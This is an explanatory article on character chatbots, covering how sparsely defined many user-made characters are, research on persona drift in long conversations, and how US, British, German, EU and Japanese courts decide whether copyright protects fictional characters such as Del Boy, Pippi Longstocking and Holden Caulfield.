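Only 33% of the characters had a long description and 4% had a definition, though the share with definitions may be higher because a crawl of public pages would miss any that creators had hidden. For most characters on the site, the method is close to giving the model only a name. One of the most popular, with 333 million chats, was Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, whose greeting is "Bow down before me, you fool." If his creator wrote little else, nearly everything Sukuna said afterwards came from the company's model and from what users typed.

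At least 25.5% of the characters with English greetings belonged to an existing fictional world or other fandom. The share was 53.8% on the loosest count, which includes any character whose greeting or name mentions a figure from a fandom. Some fandoms were about real people, such as musicians and athletes.

In a game, the studio usually has more control. Kuaishou GameMind Lab's template has blanks for the character's creator to fill in, including how the character reacts to particular keywords. It also includes the player's nickname, gender and relationship with the character, so that the character speaks more casually to a friend than to a stranger.

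Users' writing can also become training data for later models. According to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), fine-tuning on PIPPA, a collection of more than a million role-play messages from an online community of enthusiasts, helped small models stay in character. Lines that fans or earlier chatbots wrote for a character can therefore shape how a later model plays it.

### Why long chats lose the character

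In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The user interviewed the character in some chats and asked for practical help in others, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon. Another language model scored the replies, and its ratings agreed substantially with one researcher's.

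Speaking style, knowledge of the character's background and consistency all declined, and faster in the practical chats. The models' answers became more like the ones they gave with no character assigned. In one test, the user asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. Gemma 3, playing Mary Sibley from the series *Salem*, at first talked about silence and the smell of blood. After 102 rounds it refused, like an ordinary assistant, even though the massacre was fictional.

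The chats were short enough for every model to process in full, so the character description was still available at the end, but its influence had probably shrunk. To predict the next token, a model gives different weights to different parts of the preceding text, a process called *attention*. A description of a few hundred words is most of the text at the start of a chat but a tiny part of it after a hundred rounds, when much of the rest consists of requests and helpful answers. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) says that prediction also tends to favour recent tokens over distant instructions.

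The subject of the chat also matters. Lu and colleagues ran conversations with a model that had not been given a character and tracked its activations. The model stayed close to its usual assistant manner in chats about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the chat was about a user's emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware. A character who listens to a user's troubles may therefore drift in a different direction from Gaston giving out recipes.

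Drift makes a character harder to recognise from the text alone. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for words and combinations of words that distinguished the characters' replies from the same model's ordinary replies, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. They found 41% fewer of these patterns by the last round, so a late reply may contain nothing that identifies the character. Testing only opening replies will therefore overstate how recognisable a chatbot is over a long conversation, and testing only late ones will understate it.

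Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted. Fine-tuning also seems to help. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated the participants in public meetings and used a program to identify the speaker from the text. The program's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 between early and late turns when the models had only prompts, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning. The length of the training conversations also matters. Kuaishou GameMind Lab first trained on 15-turn conversations and found that quality dropped after about ten turns. Training on a mix of lengths, from five to 25 turns, reduced the drop.

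## When United States law protects a character

A chatbot can play Hermione Granger in a new conversation without using any scene or sentence from the *Harry Potter* books. The copyright owner's case then depends largely on whether copyright protects the character herself, apart from the stories. The Copyright Act lists literary works, films and pictures but never mentions characters, so judges have worked out the rules case by case, mostly in disputes about drawn or filmed figures. Appeals courts in different regions use different tests, and the Supreme Court has not chosen among them.

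### Loving and fertile

*Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play by Anne Nichols, is about a Jewish man who secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman. Their fathers are furious until grandchildren reconcile them. Universal later released *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film also about such a marriage and two quarrelling fathers, and Nichols sued. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation*, Judge Hand (1930) decided for Universal. He thought that a writer could infringe by copying a character without the plot, using Malvolio as an example, though he knew of no such case. His rule was that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted".

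Hand found Nichols's young couple too undeveloped to protect. All anyone could say of them, he wrote, was that they were loving and fertile, so other playwrights were free to use a loving and fertile couple too. The fathers were more developed, but the two Jewish fathers were quite different. Nichols's was warm, patriarchal and obsessed with religion, while Universal's was tricky and vulgar and took little interest in his grandchild.

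Nichols had also submitted an analysis that matched the characters by their emotions, such as love, anger and anxiety. Hand found these words too general to be useful. Both fathers "loved" their children, but one doted on his son and the other showed his daughter affection only once. Hand preferred to judge as a spectator would, by the whole impression each character made. The same objection applies to a program that rates two characters as similar because both are brave and sarcastic.

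### Sam Spade

In 1930 Dashiell Hammett and his publisher sold Warner Bros. the film, radio and television rights to his detective novel *The Maltese Falcon* for $8,500. Hammett kept using its hero, Sam Spade, and in 1946 he licensed the character for a weekly radio series. Warner sued, claiming it had bought the characters along with the story.

In *Warner Bros. Pictures, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.*, Judge Stephens (1954) decided against Warner, first because its contract set out in detail what it was buying, including the title, and did not mention the characters. Detective writers since Poe had carried their heroes from one story to the next, so Stephens would not assume that Hammett had given up the right to do the same. His second reason was that copyright might protect a character who "really constitutes the story being told", but not one who is "only the chessman in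 the game of telling the story". Stephens considered Spade a chessman, so Hammett could have reused the character even if he had sold the whole copyright.

The ruling let one author keep his detective but made it harder for other authors to stop people copying their characters. In *Gaiman v. McFarlane*, Judge Posner (2004) called it wrong and thought that the Ninth Circuit, which had issued it, had since abandoned it. In *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co.*, however, Judge McKeown (2020) treated "the story being told" as a test that an owner can still use in the Ninth Circuit, for literary and drawn characters alike. She also called it a high bar, because few characters dominate a story so thoroughly that it becomes a character study.

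### The Batmobile

The test that owners usually rely on in the Ninth Circuit comes from a case about a car. Mark Towle sold replicas of the Batmobile, as it looked in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, for about $90,000 each. DC Comics, the publisher of *Batman*, sued him. Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, drew three requirements from earlier decisions for a character in a comic book, television programme or film:

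- The character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities. In other words, it needs a visible form and also something like a personality.
- The author must have delineated it well enough for people to recognise it wherever it appears. Its traits have to stay consistent, though its looks may change.
- It must be especially distinctive and contain some unique expression. A magician in standard magician's clothes fails.

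The Batmobile met all three requirements. It had appeared in pictures since 1941, and although its shape varied, it nearly always looked like a bat, carried the latest weapons and helped Batman to fight crime. Ikuta also counted its unusual name in its favour.

Several actors have played James Bond, but a California court found in 1995 that his traits always stay the same. Ikuta repeats the court's list of them: cold-bloodedness, overt sexuality, martinis "shaken, not stirred", marksmanship, the "license to kill", physical strength and sophistication. A similar list would work as a persona prompt for a language model.

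Judges have begun to apply the test to generative AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a federal court relied on *Towle* when it let film studios proceed with claims about dozens of characters against MiniMax, which makes a video generator.

### Why Eleanor failed

In the four films connected with *Gone in 60 Seconds*, car thieves give each type of car on their list a woman's name, and "Eleanor" is a Ford Mustang. Denice Halicki, who owns the copyrights in the first three films, claimed that a line of Mustangs licensed by the Carroll Shelby companies copied Eleanor. In 2008, an earlier Ninth Circuit panel had suggested that Eleanor might qualify as a character, noting that things go wrong whenever the hero tries to steal the car. Judge Kernodle (2025), in *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki*, held that the suggestion was not binding and that Eleanor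 failed every part of the *Towle* test.

Eleanor obviously had physical qualities. Kernodle looked for conceptual qualities, such as will, emotion, personality, speech, thought or dealings with other characters, and found none. The heroes always drive the car. Halicki suggested that Eleanor was jealous in a scene where the engine dies while the hero's girlfriend is in the car. Kernodle pointed out that this Eleanor was old, rusty and badly in need of repair. He considered the car more a prop than a character.

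On consistency, he noted that the eleven Eleanors differed in appearance. Some were yellow and black, one was grey and black, and one was a rusty wreck that no viewer would recognise until somebody said its name. The thieves took most of them with little trouble, and fewer than half showed any damage, although Halicki argued that Eleanor was always hard to steal and always severely damaged. Halicki also cited Eleanor's evading the police and surviving jumps, but the drivers deserved the credit for those.

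Kernodle also found that Eleanor was not distinctive, since he saw nothing to separate it from the sports cars in other action films. He counted its name against it too, because the thieves had chosen ordinary names so that they could discuss their targets discreetly.

The 2008 and 2025 panels used much the same wording but leaned in opposite directions, largely because by 2025 somebody had checked each claimed trait against every appearance of the character. An owner naturally lists the traits that help its case, and a list made from memory can be wrong.

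A chatbot character easily shows Kernodle's signs of a conceptual character, because any character who can hold a conversation speaks, appears to think and interacts with others. The physical half of the requirement is harder to meet for a character who exists only in prose.

### Characters made only of words

Ikuta wrote her test for comics, television and film. She noted that the Batmobile was "not a mere literary character" because it had appeared in pictures, and McKeown said the same of the characters in her case. In the Ninth Circuit, where many AI companies have their headquarters, a character known only from a novel may have to meet the "story being told" test instead.

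Posner explained that judges treat characters in prose differently because readers imagine much of their appearance for themselves. On the first page of *The Maltese Falcon*, Hammett describes Spade's long jaw, hooked nose and yellow-grey eyes, and compares him to a blond Satan. Even so, Posner wrote, one hardly knows what Spade looked like, whereas everyone knows what Humphrey Bogart, who played him in the 1941 film, looked like. A judge can compare a suspect drawing with Mickey Mouse, but a literary hero has no single image to use for comparison.

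This argument works well for faces but is weaker for speech and thought, which novels convey better than drawings do. The strongest modern case for protecting a literary character depended on them. In 2009 Fredrik Colting, a Swedish author, published a novel about a 76-year-old man called Mr. C, who is plainly Holden Caulfield, the teenage narrator of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Salinger sued in New York. Judge Deborah Batts found Holden sufficiently delineated to support an infringement claim, according to an account from the Federalist Society, a lawyers' association, and temporarily blocked publication in the United States.

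The ABA Journal quotes her list of what the two men share. Both lie often, complain constantly, wear a red hunting cap, wonder about birds in winter and like standing still in museums. Both also overuse "goddam", "phony" and "lousy", and say that things "kill" them. Almost nothing on the list depends on a picture. During the case, Batts described Holden as a portrait in words, and FindLaw's *Salinger Sues* argued that his way of speaking was itself a reason to protect him.

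An appeals court set the order aside in 2010 because Batts had applied the wrong standard for stopping a book before trial, but it agreed that Salinger would probably win. The parties then settled, so no court issued a final judgment on Holden. Publishers Weekly's *Salinger's Last Stand* reported that the case was the first to explicitly protect a single character in the Second Circuit, the region that includes New York. That seems too strong, since a New York judge had protected Tarzan in 1981 and the circuit's appeals court had protected Superman in 1940.

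Courts have tended to refuse protection to characters described only briefly in writing. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit held that the characters of *Cargo*, a proposed television series, were too "lightly sketched" to protect. McKeown's case concerned the Moodsters, five creatures that each stood for an emotion. Their creator, Denise Daniels, said that Disney had copied them in *Inside Out*. Her 2005 pitchbook gave each one a few short paragraphs. Zip, for example, had an infectious laugh and woke up every morning with a smile. Later versions dropped these details. The Moodsters changed from insect-like creatures into small bears, and the angry one was called Roary, then Rizzi, then Razzy. McKeown held that only the link between each figure and its emotion had lasted, and that this link was an idea, which copyright does not protect.

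The pitchbook entries resemble what a creator on Character.AI might write in a description box. A character that exists only in a few such lines probably has no protection of its own, however many people chat with it.

Most of the characters that users ask chatbots to play are in a stronger position, because they have appeared in films, comics or games as well as in print. Towle lost even though he had copied the television and film Batmobiles, which other companies had made under licence and which looked unlike any in the comics. Ikuta held that the owner of an original work can sue over a copy of an authorised adaptation, to the extent that the copied material came from the original. Rowling's copyright could therefore still cover a chatbot's Harry Potter that owes more to the films than to the novels.

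Legal protection is weakest for characters from novels that have never been filmed, and language models have also learned the least about them. Fame increases both the protection and what models learn, because adaptations give a character a specific appearance and lead people to write more about the character online.

Vallens (2026), in *The Character Without an Author*, a law firm's overview, asks whether many conflicting AI versions could make a character too inconsistent for copyright to protect. Courts have not answered this question. Kernodle and McKeown both considered every version of the character before them, but the owners had made or authorized all of those versions. It would be strange if unauthorized chatbots could destroy a copyright by portraying a character badly. An owner may take a greater risk by licensing a character to a chatbot that drifts out of character after fifty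 replies.

### Catchphrases and trademarks

A chatbot that orders a martini "shaken, not stirred" infringes nothing by that phrase alone, because copyright does not cover short phrases.

The phrase can still help the owner, because judges count it among the traits that make the character distinctive. The list of traits that won protection for Bond includes "Shaken, not stirred", and the list of what Colting copied includes Holden's pet words. Names help in the same way. Nobody can copyright the word "Batmobile", but Ikuta treated it as evidence of a distinctive character. Posner counted both the name of the comic-book character Count Cogliostro and what he "knows and says" among his distinctive traits.

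In court, a catchphrase can help show that the original character deserves protection and that the later one is a copy, but neither use gives the character's owner rights to the phrase itself. Chatbots tend to overuse catchphrases, so their output may contain more of this evidence than a human imitator's would. Removing the phrase removes that evidence but leaves any other similarities between the characters.

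Trademark law can protect a character's name, picture or catchphrase if the owner uses it as a brand, for instance on toys. The protection lasts as long as that use continues. DC Comics also sued Towle for trademark infringement, because he had advertised his cars as Batmobiles and used bat emblems. He argued that DC had waited too long to sue, but Ikuta rejected that defence because he had deliberately exploited the Batman marks. When a character says a catchphrase in a chat, the phrase is not usually being used to sell anything. A company that puts the phrase in its chatbot's name or advertising runs a much greater risk.

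### Characters partly in the public domain

Copyright expires work by work, and a series character can appear in dozens of works. *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014) dealt with Sherlock Holmes when copyright had expired in most of the stories but not in ten late ones. Leslie Klinger was co-editing a collection of new Holmes stories, and the estate demanded a licence fee. It argued that Holmes was a complex character whom Conan Doyle had not finished creating until the last story, so nobody could use him freely until that story's copyright expired.

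Posner, who wrote this opinion too, rejected the argument. Once a story is in the public domain, other writers may use everything in it, including the characters. Copyright in the late stories covered only what they added, such as Holmes's new fondness for dogs and Watson's second marriage. Klinger could use the Holmes of the early stories but had to leave out the additions. The estate's theory would have kept Holmes in copyright until the end of 2022, 135 years after his first appearance.

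The rule is clear but hard to apply to a character's personality. In 2020 the Conan Doyle estate sued over the film *Enola Holmes*, claiming that Holmes became warm and emotional only in the late stories. The case ended without a ruling on whether copyright can protect a character's warmth. The last Holmes copyrights have since expired in the United States.

Sam Spade is now at the intermediate stage. United States copyright in a work published in 1930 lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so *The Maltese Falcon* entered the public domain on January 1, 2026. Anyone may now write new cases for Spade, regardless of what the 1954 decision meant for him. Hammett published further Spade stories in 1932, and if their copyrights were renewed, what they added remains protected until the end of 2027. The 1941 film remains protected until the end of 2036.

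A language model does not separate these layers. Asked for a Spade story, it may well have him call the falcon "the stuff that dreams are made of", a line from the film that is not in the novel. Copying that line is harmless because it is a short phrase adapted from Shakespeare, but copying a longer stretch of the film's dialogue would not be.

### An invented detective

Suppose a novelist creates Maureen Tull, who exists only in prose. In the first version, she is a private detective, divorced and no longer young, who drinks too much and distrusts the police. She talks and thinks, so she has conceptual qualities, but she fails the rest of the *Towle* test. Readers could not tell her from many other fictional detectives, and she belongs with the stock characters that Posner said copyright does not protect, such as the drunken old bum and the Prussian officer who clicks his heels. Any writer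 may use her, and so may a model asked for a hard-drinking detective.

Now the novelist uses the name throughout and has Tull tell liars, "You've gone flat." A judge would count the name and the phrase as signs of a distinctive character, but Tull probably still wouldn't qualify for protection, because the character remains close to a familiar type.

In the next version, Tull is a former piano tuner. She is deaf in her left ear and wears a tuning fork on a bootlace, which she strikes on the table when she stops believing a witness. She rarely asks questions. Instead she says something she knows is wrong and waits for the witness to correct her. She lives above her former husband's chip shop and plays dominoes with him on Thursdays.

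Here the combination of details changes the answer on distinctiveness. No single detail is enough, and another writer could still invent a detective who once tuned pianos. The combination also mattered for Cogliostro. Posner agreed that nobody could own an unexpectedly knowledgeable old drunk, but Cogliostro's name, false title, knowledge, speech and faintly Moses-like face together made a character that his creators could own.

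Tull also has to stay consistent. If she keeps these habits through four novels, readers will recognize her from a page of dialogue that leaves out her name. If the second novel renames her and makes her a retired jockey, she has the same problem as the Moodsters. Protection also depends on having a human author. Vallens considers an artist who only writes a prompt describing a detective with neon tattoos and a robotic arm, and reports that the Copyright Office leans towards treating such a prompt as an idea. If a model had made up Tull from the words "hard-drinking detective", probably nobody would own her.

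If Tull has a human author and is consistent across four novels, whether she is protected depends on the court. A judge who follows Hand would look mainly at how fully she is developed, and would probably protect her, as Batts protected Holden. In the Ninth Circuit, a strict judge could say that a character who has never been pictured has no physical qualities, and turn to the "story being told" test. Under that test, Tull is an unprotected "chessman" if the novels are puzzles she solves, but she may be the story if they are about a woman losing what remains of the hearing she depends on. A licensed film would remove the difficulty by showing what she looks like.

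## Character protection in Britain, the European Union and Japan

In 2018 a theatre company began staging *Only Fools The (cushty) Dining Experience* in British hotels. While guests ate a three-course meal, actors played the characters of *Only Fools and Horses*, a BBC comedy about Derek "Del Boy" Trotter, a south London market trader, and his younger brother Rodney. The show had a new story, set at a pub quiz. The actors had a script but could improvise and talk with the guests. The assistant director wanted guests to feel that they were "having an actual conversation with Del Boy".

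Users want much the same from a character chatbot, and the team prepared much as a chatbot's developer does. The team wrote each character's drives, wants and obstacles on a whiteboard, shared clips and watched whole episodes. Some of the actors were fans who could already quote the scripts.

The family company of John Sullivan, who wrote *Only Fools and Horses*, sued over a dining show based on the series. In *Shazam Production Ltd v Only Fools The Dining Experience Ltd & Ors* (2022), John Kimbell, a deputy judge in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, held that copyright protected the character Del Boy as well as the scripts, and that the dining show infringed both. An earlier order had told the company to choose one script or one recording of the dining show. It chose a script, so Kimbell compared that with the scripts of the series and did not consider the actors' voices and gestures.

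### Del Boy on paper

No English court had decided whether copyright can protect a character, so Kimbell started with the European Union test, which both sides accepted. Under *Cofemel*, a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personality through free and creative choices. Other people must also be able to identify it precisely and objectively. In 2018, the CJEU had refused to protect the taste of a cheese because taste depends on the person tasting it.

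The family relied on five features of Del Boy:

- sales patter with repeated phrases
- French, used to sound sophisticated
- eternal optimism
- involvement in dodgy schemes
- sacrifices for Rodney

The theatre company replied that this was a vague description of an optimistic, sometimes dishonest trader. Kimbell disagreed, writing that some of the ingredients might be unoriginal alone but the combination was distinctive. He also considered Del's vanity, his gold jewellery, and the way he protects Rodney while mocking and manipulating him.

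Two of the five features are speech habits. Kimbell explained that Del misuses French phrases he might have heard around him, which shows that he wants to seem suave but fails. For example, he says "crème de la menthe" when he means "crème de la crème". A persona prompt with only the instruction "uses French" would leave out most of this, but a model that had learned Del's actual mistakes might reproduce them.

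Kimbell worried at first that much of Del Boy came from David Jason, the actor who played him. He watched three episodes with the scripts in hand and was struck by how much of the character was already in the scripts. On the first page of the first episode, Del studies himself in a mirror, says "S'il vous plait, s'il vous plait what an enigma" and announces that he gets better looking every day.

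British law protects only certain categories of work. The scripts counted as dramatic works because Sullivan wrote them to be performed. Kimbell thought it made little sense to say the same of a character, so he classed Del Boy as a literary work, a category that covers most things written, spoken or sung. This reasoning doesn't require a picture, so a character known only from a novel should also qualify, without the difficulty created by *Towle*'s requirement of physical qualities.

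The family also claimed copyright in the "world" of the series as a whole. Kimbell rejected this, and the family's lawyer could not name an English case that had protected an imaginary world.

The judge called the evidence of copying "overwhelming and obvious". The team had worked from broadcasts, not Sullivan's scripts, but English law covers indirect copying. A model that learned Del Boy from transcripts would be in a similar position. One that learned him from fan wikis might be too, though a wiki contains less of the original.

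In case he was wrong about the character, Kimbell also ruled that the show had copied a substantial part of the scripts. The features he listed included catchphrases such as "Lovely Jubbly", which Sullivan had adapted from an advertisement for a frozen orange drink, and Rodney's "I don't believe you". The theatre company objected that the words of Rodney's phrase are ordinary. Kimbell said this missed the point, because Rodney uses them when Del has humiliated him, and the show used them in exactly the same way. Kimbell treated catchphrases as part of what the show had taken, whereas in the United States they mainly serve as evidence that a character is distinctive or that somebody copied it.

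The ruling on the scripts was enough to decide the case, so a later judge could more easily set aside the ruling on the character. *Literary characters as copyright works*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, also notes that the decision comes from the most junior of the United Kingdom's intellectual property courts.

### Pippi Longstocking

Kimbell took some reassurance from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice had already protected a character from children's books. In January 2010 the discount supermarket chain Penny advertised carnival costumes with pictures of a girl and a young woman dressed as Pippi Longstocking, according to Noerr's *Advertisement of Pippi Longstocking costume does not violate unfair competition law*. The heirs of Pippi's creator, Astrid Lindgren, sued Penny.

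In 2013 the German judges held that copyright can protect a literary character separately from the plot. They thought a written character could be as clear as a drawn one. Words convey appearance less fully than a drawing, they reasoned, but can make up for this by portraying personality in much finer detail. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Posner, who had used the limits of written description to explain why prose characters are harder to protect.

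They still set a strict test. The author must give the character an unmistakable personality by combining distinctive qualities with particular outward features. The character is more likely to stand apart from the plot if its traits recur in different situations, as they do in a series. Pippi passed because she is always cheerful, though her mother is dead and her father has left her, and because she is rich, superhumanly strong, fearless, disrespectful, and full of imagination and wordplay.

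The costume did not infringe copyright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, copyright protected the character's combination of appearance, personality, abilities and behaviour, so copying the hairstyle, freckles and clothing was not enough, even though anyone could see who the costume represented. The heirs then sued under unfair competition law and lost again in 2015.

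A text chatbot may never mention Pippi's plaits, but it can reproduce her boasting, her jokes and her contempt for authority, which the costume left out. A German court might therefore find infringement more easily in the chatbot's text than in the costume.

A later case supports this, at least for writing. Hogan Lovells' *Lindgren heirs win in dispute over Pippi Longstocking lyrics* describes a Hamburg Regional Court decision about the German theme song of the Pippi television series. The court held that the lyrics infringed copyright in the character and ordered the lyricist and the publisher to pay damages. D Young & Co's *Pippi Longstocking* explains that the judges considered only the words, not the music. The lyrics are about as long as one chatbot reply. They give Pippi a colourful house, a monkey and a horse, and she says that she makes the world the way she likes it. *GEMA v. OpenAI*,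 a later Munich case about song lyrics, instead concerned wording that a model had memorised.

Maureen Tull, the invented detective, would probably have a better chance of copyright protection in Germany than in the Ninth Circuit. Her habits recur through four novels, and she has her own way of questioning witnesses and a tuning fork that readers can picture.

In *Moneypenny* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that trade mark law can in principle also protect a fictional character's name in the way it protects a title. The character must count as a work in its own right for the purpose of title protection.

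### How the Court of Justice tests copying

National courts in the European Union decide character cases, but the CJEU interprets the copyright concepts they share. In December 2025, it explained how to test for infringement in response to two disputes about furniture. A Swedish manufacturer had accused the retailer Mio of copying its dining tables, and a Swiss manufacturer had accused the online retailer konektra of copying its modular furniture.

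The tables and the modular furniture had to meet the same standard of originality as any other work, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). Choices dictated by technical constraints do not count, nor do free choices that don't bear the imprint of the author's personality. Judges may not presume that a choice was creative and must identify the creative choices themselves, according to IPPT's summary, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025). For Tull, that would mean setting aside the drinking and the distrust of the police and pointing to details such as the tuning fork and the deliberate mistakes.

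The author's intentions count only if the work expresses them. Sullivan claimed to know Del Boy's backstory in fine detail, but any details he kept to himself would remain ideas. What a novelist says about a character in an interview doesn't count either, although a language model may have been trained on the interview as well as the books.

To decide infringement, a judge asks whether the later work recognisably reproduces creative elements of the earlier one. It does not matter whether the two make the same overall impression or how original the earlier work is. Hand, by contrast, compared characters by the whole impression each made on a spectator. If European judges apply the furniture test to fiction, a story could infringe by taking one original, recognisable element, even if its mood and setting were different. A story that felt like *Harry Potter* but shared only stock elements with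 the books would not infringe.

Arguing that someone else could have invented the same thing also does not help a defendant. Independent creation does not infringe, but the defendant has to show that it actually happened.

D Young & Co point out that the CJEU did not say who must recognise the copied elements. This matters for characters because a devoted reader may recognise Holden Caulfield from two sentences when other readers would not.

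In 2009 the CJEU held that copyright could protect an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article if the extract expressed the author's own intellectual creation. An unusually inventive catchphrase might therefore be protected by itself in the European Union, but a two-word phrase such as "lovely jubbly" would have a much weaker claim.

CJEU judgments since Brexit do not bind British courts, and Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026) describes British and EU law as diverging, particularly on applied art. Kimbell's ruling relied on the older European cases.

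### Parody and pastiche

A 2001 EU directive allows member states to permit the use of protected works for caricature, parody or pastiche. Britain added such an exception in 2014, but the use must also be "fair dealing", which depends largely on how much the user takes and whether the result competes with the owner.

The CJEU defined parody in *Deckmyn* (2014). A member of a Belgian nationalist party had adapted an old comic book cover for a calendar, replacing the hero who throws coins to a crowd with the mayor of Ghent. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery, though it need not mock the original. National judges must then balance the owner's interests against the user's freedom of expression.

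Under *Deckmyn*'s definition, an unlicensed sequel to a comedy would seem to qualify as parody. Kimbell therefore required a parody to have a target and to express some opinion about it. The dining show had neither, and its humour came from the borrowed material. He also rejected pastiche, which he defined as imitating a work's style or assembling a medley from several works. The show had copied the characters in full, with their backstories and catchphrases, and guests said that it felt like sitting in an episode. He also concluded that the use was not fair dealing, because the show competed with a licensed stage musical that opened in 2019. A commercial chatbot would face the same objection if the characters' owner had licensed a rival chatbot.

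The CJEU first defined pastiche in April 2026, in a dispute over two seconds of music. The producers of the German rap song "Nur mir" (1997) had looped a rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) without permission. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), pastiche covers creations that evoke existing works, differ noticeably from them, and use some of their protected elements to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The pastiche exception does not cover every creative reuse, and it excludes concealed imitation and plagiarism.

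It is enough that a person familiar with the original would recognise the work as a pastiche, even if the user did not intend one. The court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had proposed instead that the work be "intended to be recognised as an imitation". *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) used his definition for the pastiche check in its automated copyright test.

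On September 3, 2026, the German Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling and found the sample lawful as pastiche, 27 years after the dispute began (Klassen-Rock, *Metall auf Metall*, 2026). The decision covers use since June 7, 2021, when Germany's pastiche exception took effect.

Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* argues that if the definition of pastiche includes humorous engagement, every parody is also a pastiche and the separate exception for parody has no purpose. It also calls the dialogue requirement open-ended and expects more litigation over it. The CJEU did not specifically address whether copyright protects style, according to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026). The pastiche exception matters only when a work takes protected elements, so a writer who borrows only an unprotected style does not need it. However, Emiliou had warned that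 closely imitating the style of a single work can take original elements, especially in combination. That argument could apply to a chatbot that reproduces one character's whole way of speaking.

The dining show's makers called it a tribute, a word that now appears in the CJEU's list. They would probably still have lost in an EU court, because Kimbell found that the show was not noticeably different from the series. Chatbots have the same weakness, because developers reward a model for staying in character, and the more closely it does so, the less its output differs from the original. A user who asks for Sherlock Holmes as an incompetent estate agent has a better case for pastiche than one who asks for Holmes exactly as he was. (Holmes is out of copyright, but the same would apply to a protected character.) Changing only the character's name could weaken the case for pastiche, since it would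 look like an attempt to conceal the imitation.

### Popeye in Japan

Japan's Supreme Court rejected copyright in characters themselves in July 1997. The American owners of the comic strip *Popeye* had sued a company that sold neckties with a picture of the sailor. The court held that copyright protects the individual strips, but that a character apart from them is an abstract concept, something like the figure's personality, and not itself a creative expression of thoughts or feelings. An owner therefore has to rely on particular depictions, whether drawn or written.

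This still gives cartoonists a good deal of protection. The judges said that a copied picture need not match any one frame in every detail, as long as its features show that it depicts the character. Popeye's owners lost because the Japanese copyright in the first strip with the sailor, which appeared in 1929, had expired in 1990. Later strips were protected only for what they added, the same rule Posner applied to Sherlock Holmes in 2014.

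Novelists are in a weaker position than cartoonists, because a new line of dialogue for Harry Potter may repeat nothing that Rowling wrote, whereas a new drawing of Popeye repeats features visible in the old ones. If personality is only an abstract concept, a chatbot that copied only Harry's courage and temper would take nothing protected. Rowling would have to show that its output followed the expression in particular passages, such as the details of a scene. Japan has no specific exception for parody or pastiche, so that defence would not be available if a chatbot did copy such passages.

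| | What the owner must show | Do speech habits count? | Which imitation is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | An original character, identifiable from the text, and copying of a substantial part | Yes, as part of the combination | Parody with a target, or pastiche of a style, if it is also fair dealing |
| Germany and the EU | In Germany, an unmistakable personality with particular outward features; under the CJEU's test, recognisable copying of creative elements | Probably, since Pippi's wordplay counted | Borrowing a few outward features; open parody or pastiche that differs noticeably from the original |
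| Japan | Copying from a particular drawn or written depiction | Probably only as expressed in particular passages | Using the abstract personality in new words |

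## When a generated character is similar enough to infringe

Even if a court accepts that copyright protects Maureen Tull, her author still has to prove that a language model's scene with a similar detective took enough of the character to infringe. In the United States, a judge or jury decides this by comparing the scene with the novels, after setting aside everything in the novels that the author doesn't own.

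### Filtering and comparing

With Tull, the filtering leaves the particular details, such as the tuning fork and the Thursday dominoes. Haviv and colleagues describe the remaining protection as thin or thick. A news article has thin protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copying, because it consists mostly of facts. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe. They add that the filter changes over time, since an original element can become a convention that nobody owns. This probably happened to the detective's slower friend who narrates the case.

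Filtering can go too far. In a 1995 Second Circuit case about children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels, the defendant wanted the judges to ignore every element that was unoriginal by itself. The judges replied that by this reasoning no painting could be original, because other painters have already used all the colours. Judges therefore still consider how an author selected and combined ordinary parts.

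The Second Circuit usually asks how an *ordinary observer* would see the two works. In Judge Hand's classic wording, from a 1960 dispute over printed cloth, an observer who was not looking for the differences would overlook them and find that both works had the same appeal. If the earlier work mixes protected and unprotected elements, as nearly every novel does, judges imagine a *more discerning observer*, who compares only the protected elements. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a recent case in which a writer compared her unfinished drafts with another author's novels. The court compared theme, setting, characters, plot, sequence, pace, and total concept and feel. It would not treat all six drafts as a single work, because the last one differed too much from the others. The owner of a character with many versions might meet the same objection if she matched a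 chatbot's lines with details scattered across those versions.

The Ninth Circuit compares works using two tests. Under the *extrinsic test*, a judge disregards unprotected elements and looks for specific similarities in plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events, often with the help of experts. Under the *intrinsic test*, a jury decides without experts whether an ordinary reader would find the two works similar in total concept and feel. The plaintiff has to satisfy both tests, and a judge can end the case before trial if there are too few extrinsic similarities. In 2017 a Los Angeles judge found that *Axanar*, a *Star Trek* fan film project, was similar enough to *Star Trek* under the extrinsic test. He left the intrinsic test to a jury, but the parties settled before trial.

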